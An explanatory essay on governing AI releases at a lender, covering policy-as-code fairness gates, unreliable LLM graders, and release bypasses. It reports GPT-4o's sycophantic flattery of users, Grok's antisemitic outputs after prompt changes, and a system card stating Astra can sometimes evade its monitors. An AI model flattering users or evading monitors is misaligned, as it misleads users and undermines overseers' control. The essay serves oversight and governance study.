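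Separation also protects against errors that the developers can't see. Suppose the lender's engineers misread a code in the repayment records and count some defaulted loans as repaid. They train the model on those records and test it on records with the same mistake, so it passes. An outsider who asks where the labels came from is much more likely to find the problem than the same team running another test.

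Many financial firms organise these roles as three lines of defence. Business units and developers manage the risks their own work creates. Risk and compliance staff challenge them and set limits. Internal auditors examine whether the whole arrangement works. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued with SR 11-7, fits this pattern by assigning validation to staff who did not develop the model and assessment of the overall framework to internal audit.

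In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with softer guidance. The Federal Reserve still describes effective challenge as work for people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. But under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. The agencies no longer expect a review at least once a year, and timing depends on the model. Supervisors will not criticise non-compliance with the guidance by itself, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

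OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. It said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. American banks therefore have more freedom to decide how separate their validators should be.

### Moving the check without moving the authority

Supporters of integration can accept nearly all of this. They reply that independence depends on who has authority over a check, not on where the check runs. The lender's committee could set the limit on the gap between age groups and be the only body able to change it or grant a waiver, which is a recorded, time-limited permission to release despite a failed check. Engineers would run the pipeline that applies the limit every Sunday, but they would not decide what counts as a pass.

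The 2011 guidance supports this reply. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. They accepted that developers may be the best people to do some validation work, as long as an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks. Their standard also counts against detached oversight, because effective challenge requires influence as well as independence. The lender's committee has sound incentives, since nobody on it gains from a release, but it lacks influence because it can't stop a model without asking an engineer.

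The reply is weaker where it depends on ordinary peer review. Regulators often require separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change cannot be the only one who approves it. DORA recommends meeting this requirement by having a colleague review the change and recording the approval in the development platform. That satisfies the rule, but the colleague may have the same manager and deadline as the author. A second engineer on the lender's team, for example, still has a stake in the release.

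Engineers also keep considerable practical control over a check that runs on their systems. They might leave the committee's limit alone but change the test data, or move a release to a route that skips the check. Technical protections can make this harder, but someone still has to administer them. If no committee member can read the code that applies the limit, the committee has to take the engineers' word that it works. The developer is then the only source of assurance, which the 2011 guidance warned against.

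An automated check also covers only what somebody has thought to test. Bank validators are supposed to examine whether a model's design, data and assumptions make sense, and to compare it with other approaches. The lender's pipeline can measure the gap between age groups every week, but it can't detect that repayment records from a period of emergency government support are a poor guide to the present. People still have to do that work, and it may take months. Putting checks in the pipeline could free time for such reviews, though managers could also use it as an excuse to cancel them.

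Validators who work alongside the release team will understand the pipeline better, but they may come to share the team's priorities. Regulators in 2011 held that people have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are more separate from its development. The lender would want validators who can read the pipeline's code and whose pay doesn't depend on anyone in engineering. A large bank can hire such people, but a lender with six engineers may not have enough staff to keep the roles apart.

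## Turning a written requirement into an automated check

The lender's AI policy contains the sentence "the credit model must not discriminate", which the pipeline can't evaluate as written. Before the risk committee can have authority over a check, somebody has to turn the sentence into a calculation with a pass mark, and the choices they make in doing so affect which models pass.

A principle like fairness doesn't specify what developers should build, which metric they should watch or what result should trigger action, and people in the same organisation can interpret it differently. Nirujan and colleagues call this the "policy-to-code gap". *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents a policy format that lawyers can read and software can run, reports that discussions easily end in policies too abstract to act on.

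### Six choices behind one rule

The first choice is what "discriminate" means. It could mean that the model uses a protected characteristic such as age, that it approves fewer people from one group, or that it makes more mistakes about one group. The lender's model passes the first test because age isn't an input, but it could still fail the other two. The meaning also varies between systems. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* that fairness in a language model can mean equal accuracy across groups, or answers that depend on a question's content and not its wording. The assistant would therefore need a different check from the scoring model.

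Suppose the committee decides that unequal results by age matter. It then has to choose between approval rates and equal opportunity as the metric, and that choice determines which data the lender can use. The lender can calculate approval rates by running a candidate model on any set of past applications. Equal opportunity depends on who would have repaid, which the lender knows only for people it lent to. That metric therefore leaves out everyone the lender refused, who are the people the requirement is mainly meant to protect.

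The check also needs data that include the protected attribute, even if the model doesn't use it. Age is on every application form, but ethnicity usually isn't, so the lender would have to ask for it or guess it from names and addresses, and guessing would add errors. The law may also restrict such data. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract rules from policy documents. One rule, from the EU's AI Act, requires providers to verify and document that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect bias. Even with age, someone has to decide where to divide the groups. If "younger" means under 40, the group's average could hide a large gap for applicants in their early twenties.

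The committee sets the limit at 10 percentage points, a number that doesn't come from statistical theory. Approval rates of 50% and 41% would pass, but so would rates of 12% and 3%, even though older applicants would then be four times as likely to get a loan. A limit on the ratio between the rates would treat these cases very differently.

The lender also has to decide what happens when a model fails. Blocking it leaves the previous model in service, and that model's gap may be larger. The lender could compare the two gaps, hold the candidate for a person to review, or withdraw both models and assess applications by hand. One system that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed can quarantine or revoke a model that breaches a fairness threshold. A lender that does this needs a backup way to decide applications.

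Finally, the check needs an owner, a named person who responds when a model fails. The lender's existing warning about younger applicants has none.

### The rule as code

Policy as code puts the result of these choices into a form that a policy engine can evaluate. Opdebeeck and colleagues describe two parts, a rule and the action to take when something violates it. Few open-source policies concern model behaviour, but writing one is easy. This example uses Rego, the language of the engine Open Policy Agent:

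```rego
package lender.release

deny contains msg if {
    gap := abs(input.approval_rate.older - input.approval_rate.younger)
    gap > data.limits.age_gap
    msg := sprintf("Approval gap of %v points is over the limit", [gap])
}
```

The evaluation stage supplies the two approval rates as percentages. The engine calculates the gap between them and produces a message if it exceeds the limit. The lender's pipeline stops the release whenever it receives a message. The limit of 10 is in a separate file that only the committee can change, so members who can't read Rego can still see and control the number.

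This rule has a dangerous flaw. If an engineer renames the field "younger" to "under_30", the engine can't calculate the gap, so it produces no message and the release goes ahead. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns about this kind of failure, in which a wrong assumption about the input creates a rule that never matches and never raises an error. It is safer to refuse every release unless the conditions for approval hold:

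```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.group_size.older >= 5000
    input.group_size.younger >= 5000
    abs(input.approval_rate.older - input.approval_rate.younger) <= data.limits.age_gap
}
```

A missing field now stops the release. Engineers should also test the rule with a made-up model that ought to fail, because a rule that has never blocked anything may be broken.

Language models can help draft such rules, but somebody still has to check for omissions. When Datla and colleagues tested their software, it covered 55% of the AI Act passages in which human annotators had found rules, and 71% to 76% of such passages in three other documents.

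### What a 10-point limit does with 500 applicants

The second version requires 5,000 applicants in each group because small samples give unreliable estimates. The pipeline measures approval rates on a sample, so the measured gap will differ somewhat from the true gap across all applicants.

Suppose the true approval rates are 50% for older applicants and 42% for younger ones. The gap is 8 points, so the model should pass. With *n* applicants in each group, the standard error of the measured gap (roughly, its typical distance from the true gap) is:

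√(0.50 × 0.50 / *n* + 0.42 × 0.58 / *n*)

With 500 applicants per group, the standard error is about 3.1 points. The limit is only 2 points above the true gap, or 0.64 standard errors. A normally distributed measurement will be at least that far above its average about 26% of the time, so the rule will block an acceptable model about one time in four.

A model with true rates of 50% and 38% has a 12-point gap and should fail, but by the same calculation it has about a 26% chance of passing.

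| True approval rates | Applicants per group | Correct result | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 42% | 500 | Pass | 26% |
| 50% and 42% | 5,000 | Pass | 2% |
| 50% and 38% | 500 | Block | 26% |
| 50% and 38% | 5,000 | Block | 2% |
| 50% and 38%, with three fresh attempts | 500 | Block | 60% |

If the lender used a fresh sample of 500 per group for each weekly retraining, it would block an acceptable model about 14 times a year. Its engineers would probably soon ask for a higher limit. Checking more characteristics would block acceptable models more often. With four independent checks and a true gap of 8 points on each, at least one would fail about 70% of the time.

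The last row of the table shows what happens if engineers can retry. An engineer who doubts a failed result might draw another 500 applicants from each group and run the check again, with no intention to cheat. Each attempt has a 26% chance of passing the bad model, so the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%. Pooling the three samples into one test of 1,500 applicants per group would reduce that chance to 13%. The rule therefore has to specify what happens on a retry, and the evidence record has to include every attempt.

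The lender could instead require strong evidence that the true gap is below 10 points. With 500 applicants per group and the usual 95% confidence, the measured gap would have to be under about 4.8 points. This would stop nearly all models with a 12-point gap, but it would also block the acceptable model about 84% of the time. A larger sample is a better solution. The lender should be able to get one for age by scoring several years of old applications, but there may never be 5,000 applicants from a small ethnic minority. For small groups, it makes more sense to have a person review borderline results than to rely on the measured gap alone.

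### Checking an assistant that gives different answers

The scoring model gives the same applicant the same score each time, but the assistant may answer the same question differently. Setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't fully prevent this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to hardware factors and notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the same task three times, its overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid answers changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

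A gate for the assistant could run a fixed bank of questions against each new version. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that uses questions from real internal use, edge cases and deliberate attempts to cause trouble. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested whether such gates detect known faults by deliberately damaging an application's prompt. One damaged version reduced the policy pass rate by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate blocked it both times. A version with added bias reduced the rate by only 8 and 2 points, and the gate blocked that too. But a gate that reacts to a 2-point fall needs tight limits, which will cause false alarms unless the question bank is large.

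The lender also has to ask each question many times. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong reason for a refusal in 2% of its answers to one question. A single run has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, 50 runs have a 64% chance, and about 150 runs have a 95% chance. Even 150 correct answers in a row would only show that the failure rate is probably below 2%. No amount of sampling can prove that the assistant will never give a wrong reason.

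Ordinary code can sometimes prevent violations that sampling can't. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an instruction in a prompt makes a violation less likely but doesn't prevent it, and they recommend evaluating policies outside the model. The lender's scoring system could record the main reason for each refusal. A short program could then insert that reason into the reply and leave the assistant to explain it, or hold back any reply that gives a different reason. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) advises developers to check whether fixed rules are enough before giving a step to a language model.

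### When another model does the grading

Fixed rules can't determine whether an explanation is clear or misleading. Human reviewers can, but they can't read thousands of test answers before every release. Many developers therefore have a second language model grade the answers. Bena and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the grader needs assessing too.

Bena and colleagues asked four language models to recommend the most relevant security checks from a list, then shuffled the list. On average, between 52% and 76% of the recommendations changed, depending on the model, even though the prompt told the models to ignore the order. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs, or choices between equally relevant checks. The result is a good reason to distrust a model that chooses from a long list. Nirujan and colleagues cite it as showing that model-based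 graders change their judgements when the order of the prompt or examples changes, but the experiment didn't measure how reliable graders are.

Two studies measured how reliably models grade text. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and the smallest model changed 32%. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested a task closer to the lender's. Four models used checklists to judge 49 annotated exchanges against five regulatory criteria. They agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 points. These models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a lender could do better with a larger one.

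Graders can also give different verdicts when rerun on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four larger models ten times each, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversed about 5% of its verdicts between runs. On the close calls where its verdict ever changed, it reversed about 40%. The overall reversal rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across graders, so a lender would have to measure its own grader. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun. That study deliberately compared two closely matched models, which makes close calls more common.

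Overall scores were much steadier than individual verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the total moved by 0.5 to 1.2 points between reruns, and in Ayyagari's tests the main grader's overall verdict on whether a model beat the baseline never changed. A gate that uses the average over a large question bank should therefore be more reliable than one that fails a release over a single bad grade.

Replacing the grader causes larger changes, moving the total in *Behind Aggregate Scores* by up to four points. Ayyagari examined 15 expected rankings between pairs of models. Twelve held in every run of the main grader, but only eight held for every grader that judged them. This matters in practice because a provider can swap the model behind an unchanged name while the check keeps returning findings, as *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026)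 warns. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that editing the grader's own prompt can also shift the conclusions. An unchanged assistant could therefore fail a check it passed the day before.

Taking several votes from the same grader can add little accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns, but mainly to measure how much a grader's answers vary.

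A grader's errors matter most when the fault it checks for is rare. Suppose 2% of the assistant's explanations are misleading, and the grader catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will flag 6.3% of all explanations, and nearly four in five of those will be fine, so a gate that treated each flag as a violation would mostly be acting on false alarms.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) recommends treating a grader as a measuring instrument with known variation, and using stronger evidence to decide cases where its grades are unstable. For the lender, this would mean keeping a few hundred explanations that its own staff have graded, and running the grader on them whenever the grader's model or prompt changes. Dussert's design sends cases to a person when several graders disagree. Graders can agree on a wrong answer, so staff should also read some of the unanimous cases.

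Most of the graders in these studies are older or smaller than the best models now available. Newer ones may well be more accurate, but the lender would still have to test whichever one it used.

### What a machine can settle

The lender's requirements fall into three groups:

| What the pipeline can do | Examples at the lender |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the system meets the requirement | The gap in approval rates is within the limit; the candidate predicts defaults at least as well as the current model; the assistant gives the recorded reason for a refusal |
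| Confirm that evidence exists and is current | The impact assessment covers this version's purpose and data; the committee has signed it; somebody has recorded why the lender needs sensitive data |
| Wait for a person's decision | Payment history is a fair basis for judging young applicants; a 9-point gap has an acceptable explanation; the lender should offer this kind of loan at all |

The middle group is easy to mistake for the first. A pipeline can confirm that an impact assessment exists, has a recent date and carries the right signature, but the assessment could still be nonsense. Language models don't yet seem to be a dependable substitute for an expert reader. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), several models reviewed assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets its requirements. The models gave similar overall ratings but interpreted the four quality criteria quite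 differently.

How many rules can be tested depends on how specific the original text is. Datla and colleagues had a language model label each extracted rule as testable if it had an objective way to pass or fail. The model labelled as testable 85.7% of the rules from HIPAA's privacy rule for American health data, 75% from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 43.6% from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and 33.3% from Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The labels are rough, but the order is plausible, since privacy rules often name a specific action and the AI Act articles often require something "appropriate".

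A machine can decide even fewer of the rules than these shares suggest. A rule could count as "testable" on the evidence of logs, settings or a person's signed statement, as well as the system's behaviour. None of the testable AI Act rules relied on examining inputs and outputs, so many of them would belong in the lender's middle group.

One sentence in a policy can also belong to all three groups. For "the credit model must not discriminate", the pipeline can calculate the gap and confirm that the committee has recorded its reasons for limiting it to 10 points, but people have to judge whether those reasons are good. Under the test in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, an automated gate amounts to human judgement if checking a result is as hard as producing it.

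### Whether uncoded requirements will be dropped

Critics of automation can reasonably object that a company will enforce whatever it can code and forget the rest. Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observe that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that those requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. If the lender enforced only the testable rules from the AI Act articles, it would drop two-thirds of them. Managers who see a green tick beside "fairness" could also conclude that somebody has dealt with discrimination, when the pipeline has only compared two approval rates.

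The lender can make it harder to lose a requirement by tracking how each one is enforced. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* breaks a written policy into numbered requirements, then links each requirement to its rules and each rule back to its requirement. This exposes requirements without a rule and rules without a justification. The lender could extend the list so that every requirement has a coded rule, a required document or a named decision-maker, and set the pipeline to block a release if any entry is missing or out of date. Even a requirement that needs judgement would then block a release until somebody made the decision.

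The decision could still be a formality. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests, or too much material under time pressure, may approve everything. They argue that the rules should determine when to ask a person and what information to show them. The lender could ask for a new decision on payment history when the model's inputs change or the gap grows, and keep the earlier decision on other Sundays.

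The objection also assumes that requirements not written as code get proper attention now. The project teams that Nahar and colleagues observed mostly ignored their governance templates, and the lender's committee rarely returns to a question after launch, so these requirements may already get little attention.

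## Changes and releases that no governance check stops

The lender's 10-point limit protects applicants only if every change that could widen the gap goes through the check and a failed check stops the release. But a change can take effect by a route that has no check, or a check can produce a warning that nobody has to act on. In 2025, xAI and OpenAI each published accounts of failures like these in their own chatbots.

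### Prompts edited outside the pipeline

The lender's engineers edit the assistant's system prompt in a web console, and the new wording applies from the next conversation. This doesn't trigger the pipeline, which runs only when somebody commits code or on the Sunday timer. To check prompt edits, the lender would have to store prompts in the code repository and run its question bank on every new version. It would also have to remove the engineers' access to the console, so that only the pipeline could change the live prompt. Otherwise, review depends on engineers choosing to ask for it.

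xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had a review process for prompts when its chatbot Grok went wrong in May 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) quotes the company's statement. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to The Decoder (2025), Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI gave a start time for the change but no end time, so it is unclear how long it lasted.

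In the same statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI admitted that somebody had bypassed its review of prompt changes. Something similar had happened in February, when Grok briefly censored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

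Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot reactivated a set of retired instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

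xAI described the July change as an update with unexpected effects, not as an unauthorised edit. Reviewers may well have approved the code without seeing the prompt it would produce. A gate that only watches the prompt file wouldn't catch this, so the check has to run on the complete text that the model receives.

xAI kept its promise to publish the prompts, at least in part. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, could report from the public instructions that xAI had told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But publishing a prompt only lets outsiders read it. The July incident doesn't test the promise about unreviewed edits, because the change came through code and xAI did not report that anyone had bypassed review. It does count against the promise of round-the-clock monitoring. If the team existed by then, it either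 missed the posts or couldn't stop them quickly.

A governance check on prompt changes might not have been enough. xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying language model, but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt, and he blamed "garbage" in the foundation model (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025).

### Documents, switches and permissions

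The lender's product team edits the documents behind the assistant's index in a shared folder, and a nightly job rebuilds the index. As in Paul and Nandy's chatbot example, the pipeline doesn't detect these edits because the model hasn't changed. The person editing a document may not know that the assistant reads it. Somebody could save a draft of next year's lending rules in the wrong folder, and the next morning the assistant would explain refusals using rules that haven't taken effect. To prevent this, the lender could treat each rebuilt index as a new version and run the question bank on it before it replaces the old one.

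A feature flag is a switch that turns on code already present on the live servers, for everyone or for a chosen group. Engineers set flags in a separate dashboard and like them because they can turn off a faulty feature in seconds without a new release. The pipeline may have tested the code only with the flag off, and turning the flag on doesn't trigger another test. Grok's July failure was similar because an update activated old instructions that were still in the system.

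Testing every combination of settings isn't practical, since ten on-off flags have 1,024 possible combinations. The lender could instead test the one combination it plans to use and make the system reject any other. Turning a flag off usually restores a state that the pipeline has already tested, so engineers should be free to do that in an emergency, unless the flag controls a safeguard.

Tool permissions determine what the assistant can do besides writing text. IT staff might give it access to applicants' account records, or let it submit requests to reconsider refusals. They would make the change in the company's access-control system, so the model and prompt in the pipeline would stay the same. But the assistant's mistakes could then include wrong actions as well as wrong sentences. The release file should therefore list the permitted tools, and the system should block any others. The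 lender's committee approved a system that could only explain decisions, so it should also reclassify the assistant's risk before anyone adds a tool.

### Retraining under an old approval

Automatic retraining is a less obvious bypass because the new model does go through the pipeline. But the pipeline compares it only with last week's model and fixed limits, not with the model the committee approved.

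Small changes can therefore add up. Suppose the committee approved a scoring model with a 4-point gap between younger and older applicants, and the gap grows by 0.2 points a week. After 25 weeks the gap is 9 points, and all 25 weekly models have stayed under the 10-point limit. The committee might accept a 9-point gap, since it chose the limit, but it might also have expected the gap to stay near 4.

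To govern retraining, the pipeline could save the approved model's results and also compare every candidate with them. If a candidate's gap exceeded the approved model's by more than 3 points, the release would wait for the committee. In this example, that would happen in week 16, at 7.2 points. A new data source or a new definition of default should also require fresh approval, even if the scores barely change, because the committee approved the method as well as the results.

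### When the supplier changes the model

The lender's pipeline gets no signal when the vendor changes the assistant's language model, and the vendor may not announce it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced an April update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it expected the change to be subtle. Its release notes also lacked enough information. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the name GPT-4o.

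That update went to ChatGPT, and a business that buys access to a fixed version of a model can avoid many such surprises. The lender should ask for a fixed version and advance notice in its contract, then treat each move to a newer version as a release that has to pass the question bank. Vendors eventually retire old versions, so fixing the version only delays the change. If the vendor won't offer a fixed version, the lender can run the question bank against the live model every day, but this is weaker than a gate because it would detect a change only after applicants had started receiving the new answers.

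The vendor's safety documents can't replace these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a recent model, states that the scores it lists for earlier models may come from newer versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. A lender that approved a model based on its launch scores could therefore be using a different version under the same name.

### The GPT-4o release that testers doubted

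The April 2025 update also shows how a warning can fail to stop a release. It made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that the changes had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

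Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit concern in this testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

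No check in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of deployment. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination (made-up answers) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague warning, and it released the update because users had responded well.

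OpenAI's A/B tests were weak evidence on this point because they counted thumbs-up ratings, and the update had also trained the model partly on such ratings. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both. The tests could show that users liked the new version, but not whether flattery was the reason.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the concerns of its expert testers. That seems right, but a company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI would have done better to hold the release until it had tested the concern. It could have asked the old and new versions of the model several hundred questions in which the user was plainly wrong, and counted how often each version agreed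 with the user.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached many people in those few days.

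Editing the prompt was the fastest way to limit the damage, which is a good reason not to make every prompt edit wait for a committee. The lender could let an on-call engineer make emergency edits, as long as the pipeline recorded each edit, ran the question bank immediately afterwards and reversed the edit after a day unless the committee's delegate approved it.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers test releases early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

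The lender's warning about younger applicants has the same weakness as the testers' comments. The lender could fix this by holding the release until a named person either rejects it or grants a waiver with written reasons, which wouldn't require making the check fully blocking.

### What makes a laboratory assess a model again

Large AI laboratories also have safety frameworks, company policies for managing the most severe risks of their models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Each framework has to specify when a changed model needs a new assessment. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

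| Company | What triggers a new assessment | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed | Covered if certain risks significantly exceed those already analysed, with an analysis due within 30 days of that finding |
| Google DeepMind | First external release of a new frontier model, and later versions whose new capabilities could undermine the earlier case for release | Covered for high-risk uses of models that reach certain AI-research or misalignment thresholds |
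| OpenAI | Grounds to believe that the earlier case for release no longer holds, for instance after further training, a riskier integration or a serious incident | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight |

OpenAI's triggers in the table apply to models covered by the EU's AI Act. Separately, the company may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

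Google DeepMind has a good way to deal with small changes that add up. After training a model further, it compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the last one it released.

None of these triggers would clearly have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy or Grok's prompt changes. Those updates changed how the models behaved without obviously making them more capable of severe harm. For such changes, users depend on the company's ordinary release process. The frameworks also don't cover whether a model explains loan refusals correctly, so the lender still has to check that itself.

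### Who can stop a laboratory's release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. After approving a Risk Report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers already create.

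OpenAI said when it updated its rules in April 2025 that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to company leadership. Google DeepMind's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" when it allows limited releases to trusted testers without a full assessment. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) criticises the framework for its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

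Executives who benefit from a launch can stop a release, unlike the lender's committee, though they aren't the independent reviewers that bank regulators wanted in 2011.

Anthropic has also made the consequences of a bad assessment less automatic. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

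Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This could be true, and the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. But a conditional promise gives outsiders less to check. The policy does provide for a yearly third-party review, which covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether its safety decisions were right.

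Anthropic has also had difficulty with the timing of its evaluations. Its early policy required them every three months, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished three days late. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases, and a separate analysis for any public release that crosses the capability trigger. For internal models, the 30-day period starts when Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater, which could be after employees have begun using the model.

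### Gates before internal use

Models used only inside a laboratory can matter as much as released ones, because employees may give them access to code, computing clusters and sensitive systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI had to apply that rule in 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, met the Critical threshold. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

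In between, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other model use that involved tools. Urgent alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

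This reverses the default from April 2025, when OpenAI would have held the GPT-4o release only if testers' doubts outweighed good results. An unresolved security alert is now enough to stop work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors. That much extra computing may be reasonable for a model capable of serious cyberattacks, but the lender could use simpler checks for a model that scores loan applications.

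According to the system card, OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before employees could use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. OpenAI tightened its controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed vulnerabilities. Passing the evaluations doesn't prove that Astra is safe. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures doesn't mean the model is reliable in every setting, and that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers instruct it to.

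### Documents that arrive after the release

A laboratory can test a model before release and still not give its customers the evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page card followed three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

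Google replied that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that it was meeting its commitments. Both sides could be partly right, since Google may have tested the model on time but documented it late. But anyone choosing a model in those three weeks had to rely on Google's assurance. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a release. Google had called the first public version a "preview", while the lawmakers wanted the duty to begin as soon as the public could use a model.

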